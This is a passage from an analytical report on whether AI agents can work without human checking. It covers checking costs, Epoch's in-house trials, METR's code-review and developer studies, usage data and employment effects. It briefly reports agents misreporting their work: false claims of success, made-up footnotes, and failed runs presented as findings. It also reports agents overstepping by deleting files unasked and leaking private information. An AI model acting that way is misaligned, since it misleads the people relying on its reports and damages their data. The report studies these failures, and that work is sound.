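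At *p* = 0.65, roughly the success rate of leading models in the MIT study, the person spends 3.45 hours on average, about half the time the task takes without the agent. At *p* = 0.16, roughly Claude Fable 5's rate on the Remote Labor Index, the person spends 6.88 hours and saves only seven minutes. These rates come from different kinds of work and serve only as examples. The agent saves time whenever its success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the time the person needs to do the task, which in this example is one seventh, or 14%. If checking took four hours, the agent would have to succeed 57% of the time to break even.

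Patwardhan and colleagues made the same kind of calculation for GDPval. One of the public tasks takes a professional 404 minutes on average and costs $361, while a review takes 109 minutes and costs $86. The figures below show how many times faster the work becomes if the model's work is acceptable only when graders preferred it to the professional's.

| Model | Win rate | No checking | One attempt, then redo | Repeated attempts |
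|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

If nobody checks its work, GPT-5 is 90 times faster and 474 times cheaper than the professional. If the work is checked and a professional redoes whatever is rejected, GPT-5 is only 1.12 times faster and 1.18 times cheaper, which saves about 44 minutes and $55 per task. GPT-4o would have slowed the professional down.

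The estimates for repeated attempts assume that the model has the same chance of success each time. But models fail some tasks on every attempt, so a reviewer could reject draft after draft without getting an acceptable one. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that a professional would improve the instructions after each failure and get faster at reviewing. The estimates also leave out the time firms already spend reviewing people's work, which makes the model look less useful than it is.

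Newer models should save much more time. If reviewers accepted 84.9% of deliverables (GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate) and each step took as long as it did with GPT-5, the work would go about 2.3 times faster. But even a model that never failed would make it only about 3.6 times faster, because someone would still spend 109 minutes reading each deliverable. As models improve, checking takes up a larger share of the remaining time, which gives employers more reason to skip it.

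### When checking can stop

If nobody checks the work, every failure reaches a client or a colleague. Suppose each failure costs *L* dollars. At GDPval's average costs, and ignoring the small cost of running the model, checking every task and redoing the failures costs an average of 86 + 361(1 − *p*) dollars per task, while skipping the check costs *L*(1 − *p*). Skipping the check is cheaper if the agent's failure rate, 1 − *p*, is below 86/(*L* − 361).

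| Cost of a failure nobody catches | Highest failure rate at which it pays to stop checking |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | 13.5%, or 1 in 7 |
| $10,000 | 0.9%, or 1 in 110 |
| $100,000 | 0.09%, or 1 in 1,160 |
| $1 million | 0.009%, or 1 in 11,600 |

This calculation assumes that a reviewer catches every failure. Real reviewers miss some, so checking is less valuable and the limits are a little less strict. Even so, an agent that fails once in 100 tasks could work alone on routine memos but not on loan agreements.

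Benchmarks are too small to show that failures are rare enough for the more expensive kinds of work. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,160 tasks, an employer would need to see it complete about 3,500 tasks in a row without a failure. GDPval has 220 public tasks, and the original APEX-Agents has 480. The test tasks would also have to resemble the employer's own work.

A higher failure rate can be acceptable if the agent flags its failures. If an agent fails at 5% of tasks but flags four out of five of those failures for a person to review, only 1% of its deliverables are wrong without anyone knowing. But if it also flags half of its good work, the person has to read about half of everything it produces.

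Current agents don't reliably give such warnings, as the false reports of success on AutomationBench showed. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues didn't count how often models did this when they were right, so Anthropic's higher figure may reflect a more cautious style rather than a better ability to recognize mistakes.

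A second model that reviews the agent's work may also miss the failure if it shares the agent's weakness. In one group of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems.

An employer also needs to limit the damage any single failure can do. A 99% success rate is not enough if the remaining 1% includes a $2 million payment to the wrong account. The harness can set such a limit, for example by letting an agent approve refunds only up to $50 or draft emails but not send them. Backups limit the damage from deleted files. In the APEX-Agents tests, agents deleted files in 36 of 30,720 runs, although no task asked them to. GPT-5.2 accounted for 21 of those runs, or about one in 180 of its own. Such deletions are rare, but a firm without backups might not recover from losing essential files.

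Limits also have to cover the total damage, because an agent can repeat one mistake quickly. If it misreads the rule for lease payments, it may get all 40 forecasts wrong in the same way before anyone opens the first. An agent can also cause harm while getting the work right. In ShellBench, 11.2% of the attempts that met every requirement for correct work still failed a safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of an email.

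A firm can buy an agent long before any of this is in place. In the seven-hour example, an agent that succeeds 65% of the time saves 3.55 hours per task, worth about $190 at GDPval's average wages. GPT-5 cost less than a dollar per GDPval task to run. But if the firm stopped checking the agent's work, 35 of every 100 deliverables it sent out would be bad.

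## Trials on an organisation's own work

An employer can test an agent on tasks its staff have already done before it stops checking the agent's work. The agent gets roughly the files and instructions an employee would get. The people who would use the result decide whether it is good enough, by the standard they apply to a colleague's work.

The judges of GDPval and the Remote Labor Index never had to use the work they graded. An editor who has to publish an article knows which claims the publication couldn't defend, and a programmer who maintains software knows which quick fix will cause trouble in a year.

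AI as Normal Technology's *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* describes a broader class of long, messy tests in real settings. These tests have small samples and often need human intervention, and researchers judge them in open-ended ways, such as by reading the agent's logs. On an automatically scored benchmark, an agent can fail because a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, blocks it from a task it could have done. In an open-world evaluation, a person watching can notice this and step in. But the result depends on that person's judgment, and others can't easily repeat the test.

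### One researcher's three tasks

Epoch AI has run the most informative series of these trials, on its own work. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher there, tried to get AI agents to do three tasks that Epoch's staff had done before, and wrote up the results in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). Ho spent 30 to 60 minutes on each task. An agent succeeded if Ho would have used its output, and none succeeded. Ho also forecast when agents would succeed.

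| Task | Result in February 2026 | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website of an economic model | A working site with wrong figures and missing features | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write an article from supplied data | Readable, but with too many errors to be worth fixing | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Move a finished article to two websites | Main text copied to one site, footnotes made up | 10% | Mid-2028 |

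The economic model simulates the effects of AI automation and has more than forty parameters. Ho gave Claude Code (Anthropic's coding agent) the paper behind the model, the original website and a list of the graphs to include. Claude Code quickly built a working site that looked good, and a visitor who had never seen the original would have had no reason to doubt its predictions. But many of them differed greatly from the original's, including much lower growth in world output.

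For the article, Claude Opus 4.5 received a survey of how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, with all the results, and earlier Epoch articles as a guide to style. Its first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey's questions, and explained the forecasters' mistakes on a cybersecurity test with a theory about public attention that Ho could see no justification for. Ho's own drafts usually get a lot of comments from colleagues, so Ho gave Claude about forty comments over two rounds. The revisions solved some problems but introduced others, and Ho concluded that it would be easier to start again. The time spent on a rejected draft can therefore include commenting on it as well as reading it.

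The third task is mostly tedious copying and takes Ho about two hours. Claude's browser extension failed to copy the whole document and instead read it one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers. Ho intervened, and the article was not sent.

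Ho finds writing an article much easier than building the website, but expects agents to master the website first, because AI companies have more to gain from coding and can measure progress in it more easily. How hard employees find a task may therefore be a poor guide to whether an agent can take it over.

Three failures are weak evidence of how much of Ho's work agents could do. An agent that could handle 60% of such tasks would still fail three in a row about one time in 16. Ho also picked tasks that he expected to be hard for AI, and thinks that people who use agents more intensively could get better results from them. The models he tested are several generations old, and agents have since become much better at operating a screen. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which models play the strategy game Slay the Spire by clicking on the screen. Within six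 months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty.

### Eleven tasks in October

Epoch's second trial was larger and stricter. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks from five areas of its work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got about as much context as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. Epoch's staff graded the results by hand.

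In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting an average of 65% of the rubric's requirements for an employee's work. Epoch would hand over a task only at 100%. It would have rejected or sent back every deliverable from the leading models if an employee had submitted it.

A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model has done 65% of the work, either. Hong and colleagues point out that models may earn their points on the easier requirements. In research design, for example, models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments. If a deliverable meets 13 of a rubric's 20 items, a colleague has to find and fix the other seven, which may include the parts Epoch wanted an expert to do.

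For example, GPT-6 Astra had to test other AI models in a pilot experiment, a small trial that shows whether a larger one is worth doing. It set the models' token budget (the amount of text each could produce before it had to stop) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then mistakenly presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Counting unfinished runs as wrong could change a conclusion substantially. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly when it finishes, but 22% of its runs end without an answer, its score drops to 62%. The error could also change the order of the models, because those that reason at length would run out of tokens most often. Someone who read only the write-up would see a plausible result and might plan the full experiment around it.

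A lack of scientific knowledge is an unlikely explanation, given the model's record on science exams and in mathematics. The task also did not require rare creativity. A researcher who saw that a fifth of the answers were blank would probably have looked at a few of them.

The design task went wrong more visibly. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but its own was so crowded that the point was hard to see. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean, simple chart. Models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks where they had to pick up a pattern from examples or use judgment. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, struggled even with the well-defined tasks.

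### The task that Epoch took out

Epoch removed one task from the trial because a model could do it. Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on its first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

This may be the trial's most useful result for an employer, because it is specific about the task, the model and the standard, and Epoch acted on it. It is also evidence that Epoch's staff will accept AI's work when it is good enough. "Most of the time" still means that some charts are unacceptable, so someone has to check them, but a bad chart takes only seconds to recognise.

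If the chart had not been removed, the leading models would have done acceptable work on one of 12 tasks instead of none of 11. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that agents have mastered, agents could take over a growing part of its work while still failing the trial. Following progress towards autonomous work therefore requires the list of removed tasks as well as the scores on the remaining ones.

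The February and October results don't form a trend, because the trials had different rules. Ho gave a yes or no and allowed comments on the article, while the October trial counted the requirements met and allowed no help. By Ho's rule, October's 65% would have been zero, the same as February's zero successes in three. February's agents would presumably have earned some credit on a rubric, since they produced a functioning website and a readable article.

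### The November models

In November Hong again tested six models, this time including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general capability index. None of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee.

The index only ranks models, so the best one on it can fall short of Epoch's standard without either measurement being wrong.

The new models may have made progress even though they failed to meet the standard. A model that meets 70% of the requirements and one that meets 95% would both fail, though the second would leave a colleague far less to fix. The verdict shows whether Epoch could leave a model to do this work alone, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model would be worth using with supervision.

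Fable 5.2 did not satisfy Epoch, even though it could complete about two in five projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects came with complete briefs, whereas much of Epoch's work is deciding what would be informative. Epoch had also removed a task that a model could do, while the Remote Labor Index keeps all 240 of its projects, including those that agents can complete.

### Would another employer have accepted the work?

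The trial covered only 11 tasks, so it can't rule out that agents are ready to take over a substantial minority of Epoch's work. An agent that could do 24% of that work acceptably would still fail all of 11 randomly chosen tasks about 5% of the time, and Epoch did not choose its tasks at random.

Epoch is also an unusual employer. It publishes original research about AI, and its reputation depends on avoiding errors such as misleading graphs, which its readers would notice. A company wanting an internal summary of last month's sales might have accepted some of the work that Epoch would have sent back. On the other hand, Epoch's staff know AI models well and work mostly on computers, so agents should work better there than in many other offices.

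Trials elsewhere have had similar results, though most were at organisations that also write or do research. At the technology newsletter Platformer, a colleague of the columnist Casey Newton had Claude study the archive, write a style guide that went down to Newton's average paragraph length, and then write a column. The column, about layoffs at Microsoft, dwelt on whether AI had caused them and on the exact wording of the company's statement. The colleague judged it mediocre. When the colleague told Claude to compare the column with real ones, Claude criticised it surprisingly well, which suggests that it could recognise at least some of the faults but hadn't looked for them.

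METR's staff reached a similar verdict and found none of the models' evaluation designs useful. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in another of METR's tests. These employers all need judgment from their staff, so their experience is a poor guide for a company that processes invoices.

A harder problem is that a trial without human participants can't show how often people would pass. Epoch would have "rejected or revised" some deliverables, but people's work often needs revision too. Ho's colleagues comment on Ho's drafts, and presumably few new employees write a research report that needs no changes. If a new researcher would also have met 65% of the requirements at the first attempt, the result would mostly reflect how hard it is to get such work right the first time, rather than a weakness specific to AI. But an employee would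 then revise the draft, and the February trial suggests that agents were also bad at revising, at least at the time.

Finally, graders may be stricter when they know that software did the work, especially if the work is their own job. Ho knew which article Claude had written and had firm views about how it should read. Epoch's graders may have been fair, but a trial like Ho's can't show whether a grader disliked the AI's style or judged the work to be bad. Mixing in people's work and hiding who did what, as METR did with computer code, would help with both problems.

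### Code that passes its tests but not its reviewers

SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark that OpenAI now considers contaminated, uses real problems from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. An agent writes a change to the code and succeeds if the change passes automatic tests. In a real project, the programmers who look after the code (maintainers) review each proposed change (a pull request) and merge it into the official version only if they are satisfied.

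In August 2025 METR (2025) compared automatic tests of agents' work with human review. Its staff picked one attempt per task at random and judged whether a project could merge the change without substantial extra work. They looked for missing or wrong core functions, inadequate tests, poor documentation, bad formatting and other problems with code quality. Automatic tests of what a program does will miss most of these faults, which matter to the next programmer who has to understand or alter the code.

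A larger study followed in March 2026. METR (2026) had maintainers review code changes written by agents released between mid-2024 and mid-to-late 2025. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. According to The Decoder, four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes.

According to LeadDev, METR accounted for the graders' strictness by hiding who had written each change and mixing in human-written changes known to be good. Suppose maintainers accept 70% of those and 35% of the agents' test-passing changes. Since the maintainers also reject some good human work, some of their rejections must reflect differences of taste or an off day. Dividing 35 by 70 gives the agents an adjusted rate of 50%. METR's finding of roughly one half already includes an adjustment of this kind, so unusually strict grading can't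 easily explain it.

According to daily.dev, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was on average 24 percentage points lower than the score from the automatic tests. If a model scored 60% on the benchmark, maintainers would therefore merge 36% of its changes, or 30% if they rejected half of those that passed. Maintainers rejected changes that had passed the tests because the code was poor, because it broke other parts of the program or, most surprisingly, because it failed to do what the task required.

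METR warns against treating this as a fixed limit on what agents can do. A human programmer would read the maintainers' comments and try again, but the agents couldn't. Many of the rejected changes might have needed only small repairs. But someone has to write those comments, so these agents still needed a reviewer. An employer that merged every change that passed the automatic tests would have put a lot of poor code into its product.

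Tests can also make agents look worse than they are. OpenAI notes that the tests in open-source projects can be too strict, because they were written to check one particular change rather than every possible solution. An agent that solves the problem differently may fail even if a maintainer would have been happy with its code. METR's comparison covers only changes that passed the tests, so it leaves out these cases.

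The agents in the March study are now at least a year old, and their successors are much better at programming. A newer test on companies' own code still produced low scores. In *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026), Specific Labs describes ten tasks based on private code it licensed from businesses. In one, a billing service has stopped adding tax to invoices, and the agent has to fix it. Some businesses on the service set their own tax rate, others need a rate from an outside provider, and certain customers are exempt. The agent has to work out from the code and connected tools how the existing system handles these cases.

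Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 33.8%. Each model made 80 attempts, eight per task, so the difference between them is four attempts. Like METR's study, the test used real code, but Specific Labs scored the work with an automatic verifier. The test therefore lacks the most valuable part of METR's study, review by the people who would have to work with the result, in this case the companies' engineers.

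### Running a shop or a business

In all of these trials, someone had already decided what the agent should do. A few experiments have instead given an agent a whole operation to run. In Project Vend, which AI as Normal Technology describes as a free-form experiment, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had Claude maintain a small shop in their office. By contrast, another Anthropic project had a clear target. Claude agents built a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run, and it had to compile the core of the Linux operating system. Running a shop has no point at which the work is correct and finished. Whoever runs it has to keep deciding what to stock, what to charge and which requests to refuse, and a sale that pleases a customer can still lose money.

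*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes an even more open assignment. Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, asked Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter for people who sell equipment to local governments. The newsletter would tell them about park and water projects before the official call for bids. To produce the first issues, the model read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. It also wrote a marketing plan and set prices.

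Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this by the end of a semester. Fable 5.2's own estimate of the chance of success was 20 to 40%. Mollick stopped it when it began to schedule regular tasks and prompted for permission to send public records requests. He settled for a demonstration because he worried that the business would charge customers without giving them something of quality in return. Much of the infrastructure assumed in the plan didn't exist yet.

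The experiment tested whether the model could choose and plan a business, which goes well beyond most benchmarks, but not whether it could run one. Mollick doubts that it could do so consistently, and thinks a few hours of human work a week might be enough to make up for this. Three hours a week would be about 39 times the 20 minutes a month he had asked for. If the business attracted enough customers to earn $20,000 a year, that work would pay about $128 an hour.

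Another of Mollick's tests shows what some of those hours might be for. Fable 5.2 had to turn a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941 into something enjoyable. It used other agents to check the facts, and Mollick found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, and the next was a children's game about ringing bells. The model also interpreted poems confidently without taking into account what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but hadn't found any of them itself. Mollick isn't sure how much the instructions were to blame. An employer who wants to stop supervising has the same difficulty, because people think of many requirements only when they see a result that violates them.

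Ho expects something similar to happen to jobs as agents master more tasks. Epoch's staff prepare for podcast interviews by writing questions in advance. If Claude became better at this, staff would still have to understand the questions and ask good follow-ups, and the quality of the interview would then depend on how well they did so. Ho argues that people who reduce a job to one task and predict when AI will be able to do it will expect automation too soon. Often nobody knows what the next obstacle is until an agent has overcome the previous one.

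## Use in companies and effects on employment

Companies discover many of these obstacles only when they put agents to work. Records of real use include requests that no benchmark designer thought of, from people who need the results. But the companies that sell the agents own most of these records, and the records usually end when the agent delivers its work, before anyone has corrected or relied on it.

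### What people delegate to Claude

Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude into "automation", in which Claude completes a task with little or no input from the user, and "augmentation", in which the user learns something, works through a task with Claude or gets feedback. Automation includes instructions such as "translate this document". It also includes what Anthropic (2026) calls a feedback loop, in which, for example, someone has Claude edit an email, reads the result and asks for a more casual version. The index may therefore count a task as automated even if a person read every draft.

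Delegation in chat hasn't risen along with benchmark scores. In November 2025, Anthropic classified 52% of conversations on Claude.ai as augmented and 45% as automated. Automated use had been slightly more common in the previous report, and new product features may explain some of the change. In February 2026, the augmented share was 53%, according to PPC Land, a trade publication.

But the chat figures leave out Claude Code, where people now also give Claude long tasks. For its June 2026 report, Anthropic had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, another Anthropic product. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more when doing the same kinds of task. The median session that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat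 or Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code.

Better models explain only part of why Claude Code sessions scored higher. These sessions used Opus, Anthropic's more capable model, much more often. But among sessions that used the smaller Sonnet, those in Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Either the product encourages people to delegate more, or it attracts people who already want to. A rise in delegation therefore isn't always evidence of a more capable model. A single prompt also doesn't show that a blog post was published without anyone reading it.

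Anthropic also matched work conversations in chat and Cowork to the occupations that usually do such tasks. Conversations matched to the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third. Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn, and users took 1.53 times as many turns. So in higher-paid kinds of work, people got more output from Claude but also stayed more involved. The report also classifies 15% of the conversations that produce academic papers as "PhD level", which refers to the years of education someone would need to understand the text.

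In April 2026 Anthropic began surveying users, and it linked about 9,700 responses to records of their Claude use. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. People with at least 15 years' experience estimated the share of their tasks AI could already do at about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year of work. Respondents most often said AI would never be able to do work that needs judgment and an understanding of context. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions, so managers were apparently using Claude mostly for other work.

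The sample excludes people who rarely use Claude, and about 30% of respondents work in computing and mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. The results probably overstate how much AI can do for a typical worker. Anthropic also has an interest in the results. It earns more if customers think they can delegate to Claude, while evidence of collaboration may reassure people who worry about their jobs. Outsiders can't read the conversations to check how Anthropic classified them.

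### Codex outside programming

OpenAI's reports on Codex are more openly promotional. *The Next Era of Knowledge Work* (2026) mixes usage figures with customer stories and advice to governments on buying AI tools. It reports more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, about 20% of them knowledge workers other than developers. *How agents are transforming work* (2026) adds that the number of non-developers had grown 137-fold among individual users and 189-fold in organisations since August 2025. Multiples this large mostly reflect small starting numbers. For example, a group that reached one million after growing 137-fold would have started with about 7,300 people.

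OpenAI used an AI model to estimate, from the transcripts of a random 0.1% of individual Codex users, how long each request would take a person. By May 2026, 70.2% of these users had made at least one request estimated at more than an hour of human work, and 25.6% had made one estimated at more than eight hours. OpenAI calls these estimates directional rather than exact. The percentages include people who made only one such request among hundreds of short ones, and they don't measure whether Codex did the work well.

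Use inside OpenAI changed even faster. Until August 2025 the average employee generated less than 10% of their tokens with Codex, but by June 2026 they generated more than 85% with it. Token counts somewhat exaggerate the change, because an agent that reads files and runs code usually generates far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question. But OpenAI's lawyers, recruiters and finance staff also switched to Codex around April 2026.

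By June, the most active 1% of daily Codex users at OpenAI regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, spread over several agents. A person working an eight-hour day could give each hour of that work at most eight minutes of attention, so the agents must have worked alone for long stretches. The employees could still have checked the finished work, but OpenAI doesn't report how much of it they rejected or redid.

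OpenAI calls Codex "not a replacement for knowledge workers", the group it named on its 2025 price list. Epoch AI, which doesn't sell agents, found in its polling that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task. As benchmark scores have risen, people have delegated more and longer tasks, but there is much less evidence that they have stopped checking the results.

### Programmers with and without AI

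Usage figures can't show how long the same work would have taken without AI, so METR ran a randomised trial from February to June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when programmers had better models and were increasingly using agents. METR (2026) reports the following changes in task time when AI was allowed.

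| Programmers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 programmers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The ten returning programmers went from a slowdown to an apparent speedup, but both later intervals include zero effect. METR considers the second trial an unreliable measure of the true effect, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

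More programmers refused to do half of their work without AI in METR's later trial than in its first, even for $50 an hour. The first trial paid $150 an hour, and the lower pay probably deterred some of them too. Among those who took part, between 30% and 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

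Leaving some tasks out of a trial can hide a large speedup. For example, a programmer might have eight tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and two that take 20 hours each without it and two hours each with it. AI would cut the total from 56 hours to 20, but if the programmer submits only the first eight tasks, the trial finds no speedup. METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of programmers and tasks, so the real bias should be smaller than in this example, but it probably makes the measured speedup too low.

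Agents also made it harder to record time. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent was running, so they weren't sure how many hours to count. Others said the quality of their finished work, such as the amount of documentation or tests, depended on whether they could use AI. Some were less likely to finish tasks on which METR had forbidden AI, and one finished none of them.

In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial who works on the LessWrong website wrote that models had become strikingly more capable within months of the trial. The participant could believe that AI had slowed developers down earlier in the year, but found it much harder to believe that the newer models did. METR also thinks AI was probably making programmers faster by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup.

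The time AI saves on a task can overstate its value. In its survey on AI use, METR (2026) distinguishes speed from value because people may use AI for tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done. A programmer who uses AI to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten has saved nine hours on that task, but if nobody needed the dashboard, the employer has lost an hour of work.

Both trials measured people working with AI, so neither directly tested readiness for autonomous work. An agent that slows down an expert who keeps correcting it might still do simpler tasks alone, and one that saves the expert half a day might still need supervision throughout. The refusals in the second trial show that many programmers value AI highly, but not that they would let it work unchecked.

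### Faster research at Anthropic

AI developers employ many people with doctorates and give them early access to the best models. If agents are having a large economic effect on doctoral-level work anywhere, it should be visible at these companies.

The easiest way to look for a productivity gain from AI is to count code. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a note that METR (2026) published in July, Thomas Kwa estimates what this implies for a researcher's total output. Under a standard economic model (Cobb-Douglas), if researchers used to spend half of their time coding, eight times as much code raises total output by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This assumes that a line of code is as useful as before. If AI writes twice as many lines for the same task, the real increase in code is fourfold and output only doubles.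 Kwa argues that researchers' output has more than doubled, but notes that others at METR disagree.

METR's November estimate of the speed of progress at Anthropic is better evidence, because it measures how much the models improve rather than how much code people write. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff interviewed about 15 employees over 11 weeks and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had recently been rising 1.9 times as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

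METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computation doesn't explain the acceleration.

The estimated pace is also uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate depending on the analysis. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most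 informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work.

METR's study of what a laboratory produced with AI's help is still the best evidence of an economic effect in doctoral-level work, because an exam score is only a sign that a model might help a laboratory. But the laboratory's product is an AI model, and METR measured its improvement mostly on tasks with clear answers. It's uncertain whether the models have improved as quickly at messier work, or whether AI would speed up a chemistry laboratory nearly as much, since experiments there may take months.

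If Anthropic could double its pace using models it rates well below its own researchers, readiness for autonomous work is a poor test of whether AI matters economically.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab and the research arm of the payroll company ADP track employment at 25,000 firms over five years. In November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, these firms had 4.6 million workers whose occupations the researchers could identify. The lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) sorts over 730 occupations into five groups by exposure, roughly how much of the work AI could speed up. The table gives annual employment growth from November 2022 to April 2026.

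| Workers | Least exposed occupations | Most exposed occupations |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +2.0% | +1.1% |
| Aged 22 to 25 | +2.0% | −3.8% |

Over those 41 months, the rates for young workers add up to a fall of about 12% in the most exposed occupations and a rise of about 7% in the least exposed. The difference shrinks with age and eventually disappears. The most experienced workers, who usually earn more, have therefore been the least affected, although OpenAI's price list referred to high-income workers.

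The Stanford researchers then used Anthropic's index to see how people use Claude for each occupation's tasks. Among young workers, employment fell or grew more slowly in occupations where a larger share of this use was automated. The share of augmented use had no clear relationship with employment.

This pattern would make sense if firms were delegating junior employees' tasks to AI. Much of that work is easier to delegate because it comes with instructions from someone more senior, as the analyst's forecast did. But the index counts closely supervised feedback loops as automation. The usage data, from a March 2026 report (Anthropic, 2026), cover a single week in February 2026, while the employment figures go back to 2022. Agents can hardly have caused the early part of the decline, since even OpenAI's staff mostly used a chatbot until late 2025.

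Other studies disagree about how much AI has contributed to the fall in junior employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites one that found sharp falls in junior employment at firms that adopt AI, and fewer AI-exposed tasks in junior job postings. In Denmark, researchers found the same pattern by age, but it was unrelated to whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Another study found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring, although the original Stanford analysis had controlled for remote work and interest rates. Yale's Budget Lab found little relationship between AI exposure and total employment.

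Some tasks have disappeared from job postings, but this could happen without autonomous agents. Suppose a senior analyst used to give a junior colleague ten hours of work a week and can now do that work in three hours with a chatbot. If the junior colleague leaves, the firm may not hire a replacement, even though the senior analyst reads everything the chatbot writes.

When firms need fewer people, they often just hire less. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest that AI's effect in the United States may be showing up as slower hiring rather than higher unemployment. Slower hiring would affect young people looking for a first job before anyone else, whether the cause was AI or weak sales.

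### Call centres

Customer service should be one of the easier jobs to hand over to AI agents, because each customer's question defines a task. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), Revelio Labs, a company that sells workforce data, found that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no such fall in the previous 62 quarterly readings, which went back to 2009.

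In middle-income countries, call-centre employment rose and fell with other office and administrative work until ChatGPT appeared. Since then, it has stalled or declined while other office and administrative work has kept growing, so a general slump in office work is an unlikely explanation. Only 10.8% of the call-centre workers who moved to other jobs went into technical support, customer success or software and data, where median pay was higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

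Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, reports that employment in overseas call centres was, by contrast, still growing strongly. Torsten Slok, an economist at the investment firm Apollo, told Fortune that AI was driving the industry's growth. Work moving between countries may explain part of the disagreement, since the decline that Revelio Labs found began in high-income countries. But Revelio's figures for middle-income countries are hard to reconcile with rapid growth.

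Even a real 5.3% decline would be weak evidence that AI agents can work autonomously. If the number of calls stayed the same, each remaining worker would handle only about 5.6% more. An AI tool that suggests answers or writes up notes could save that much time, and so could an agent that answers one call in 19 without help. Employers can also cut staff for reasons other than AI. The operator TP expects to save €150 to 170 million a year through a programme that combines AI with other cost reductions, so not all of those savings can be attributed to AI.

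Headcount may fall only slightly even if AI agents are capable, because cheaper service may lead companies to offer more of it, and a firm may keep staff for complaints it doesn't want a machine to handle. Headcounts alone can't separate these effects, but a call centre's records could if they showed how many enquiries AI agents resolved without help and how many of those customers had to call again.

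### Why firms may not use a capable agent

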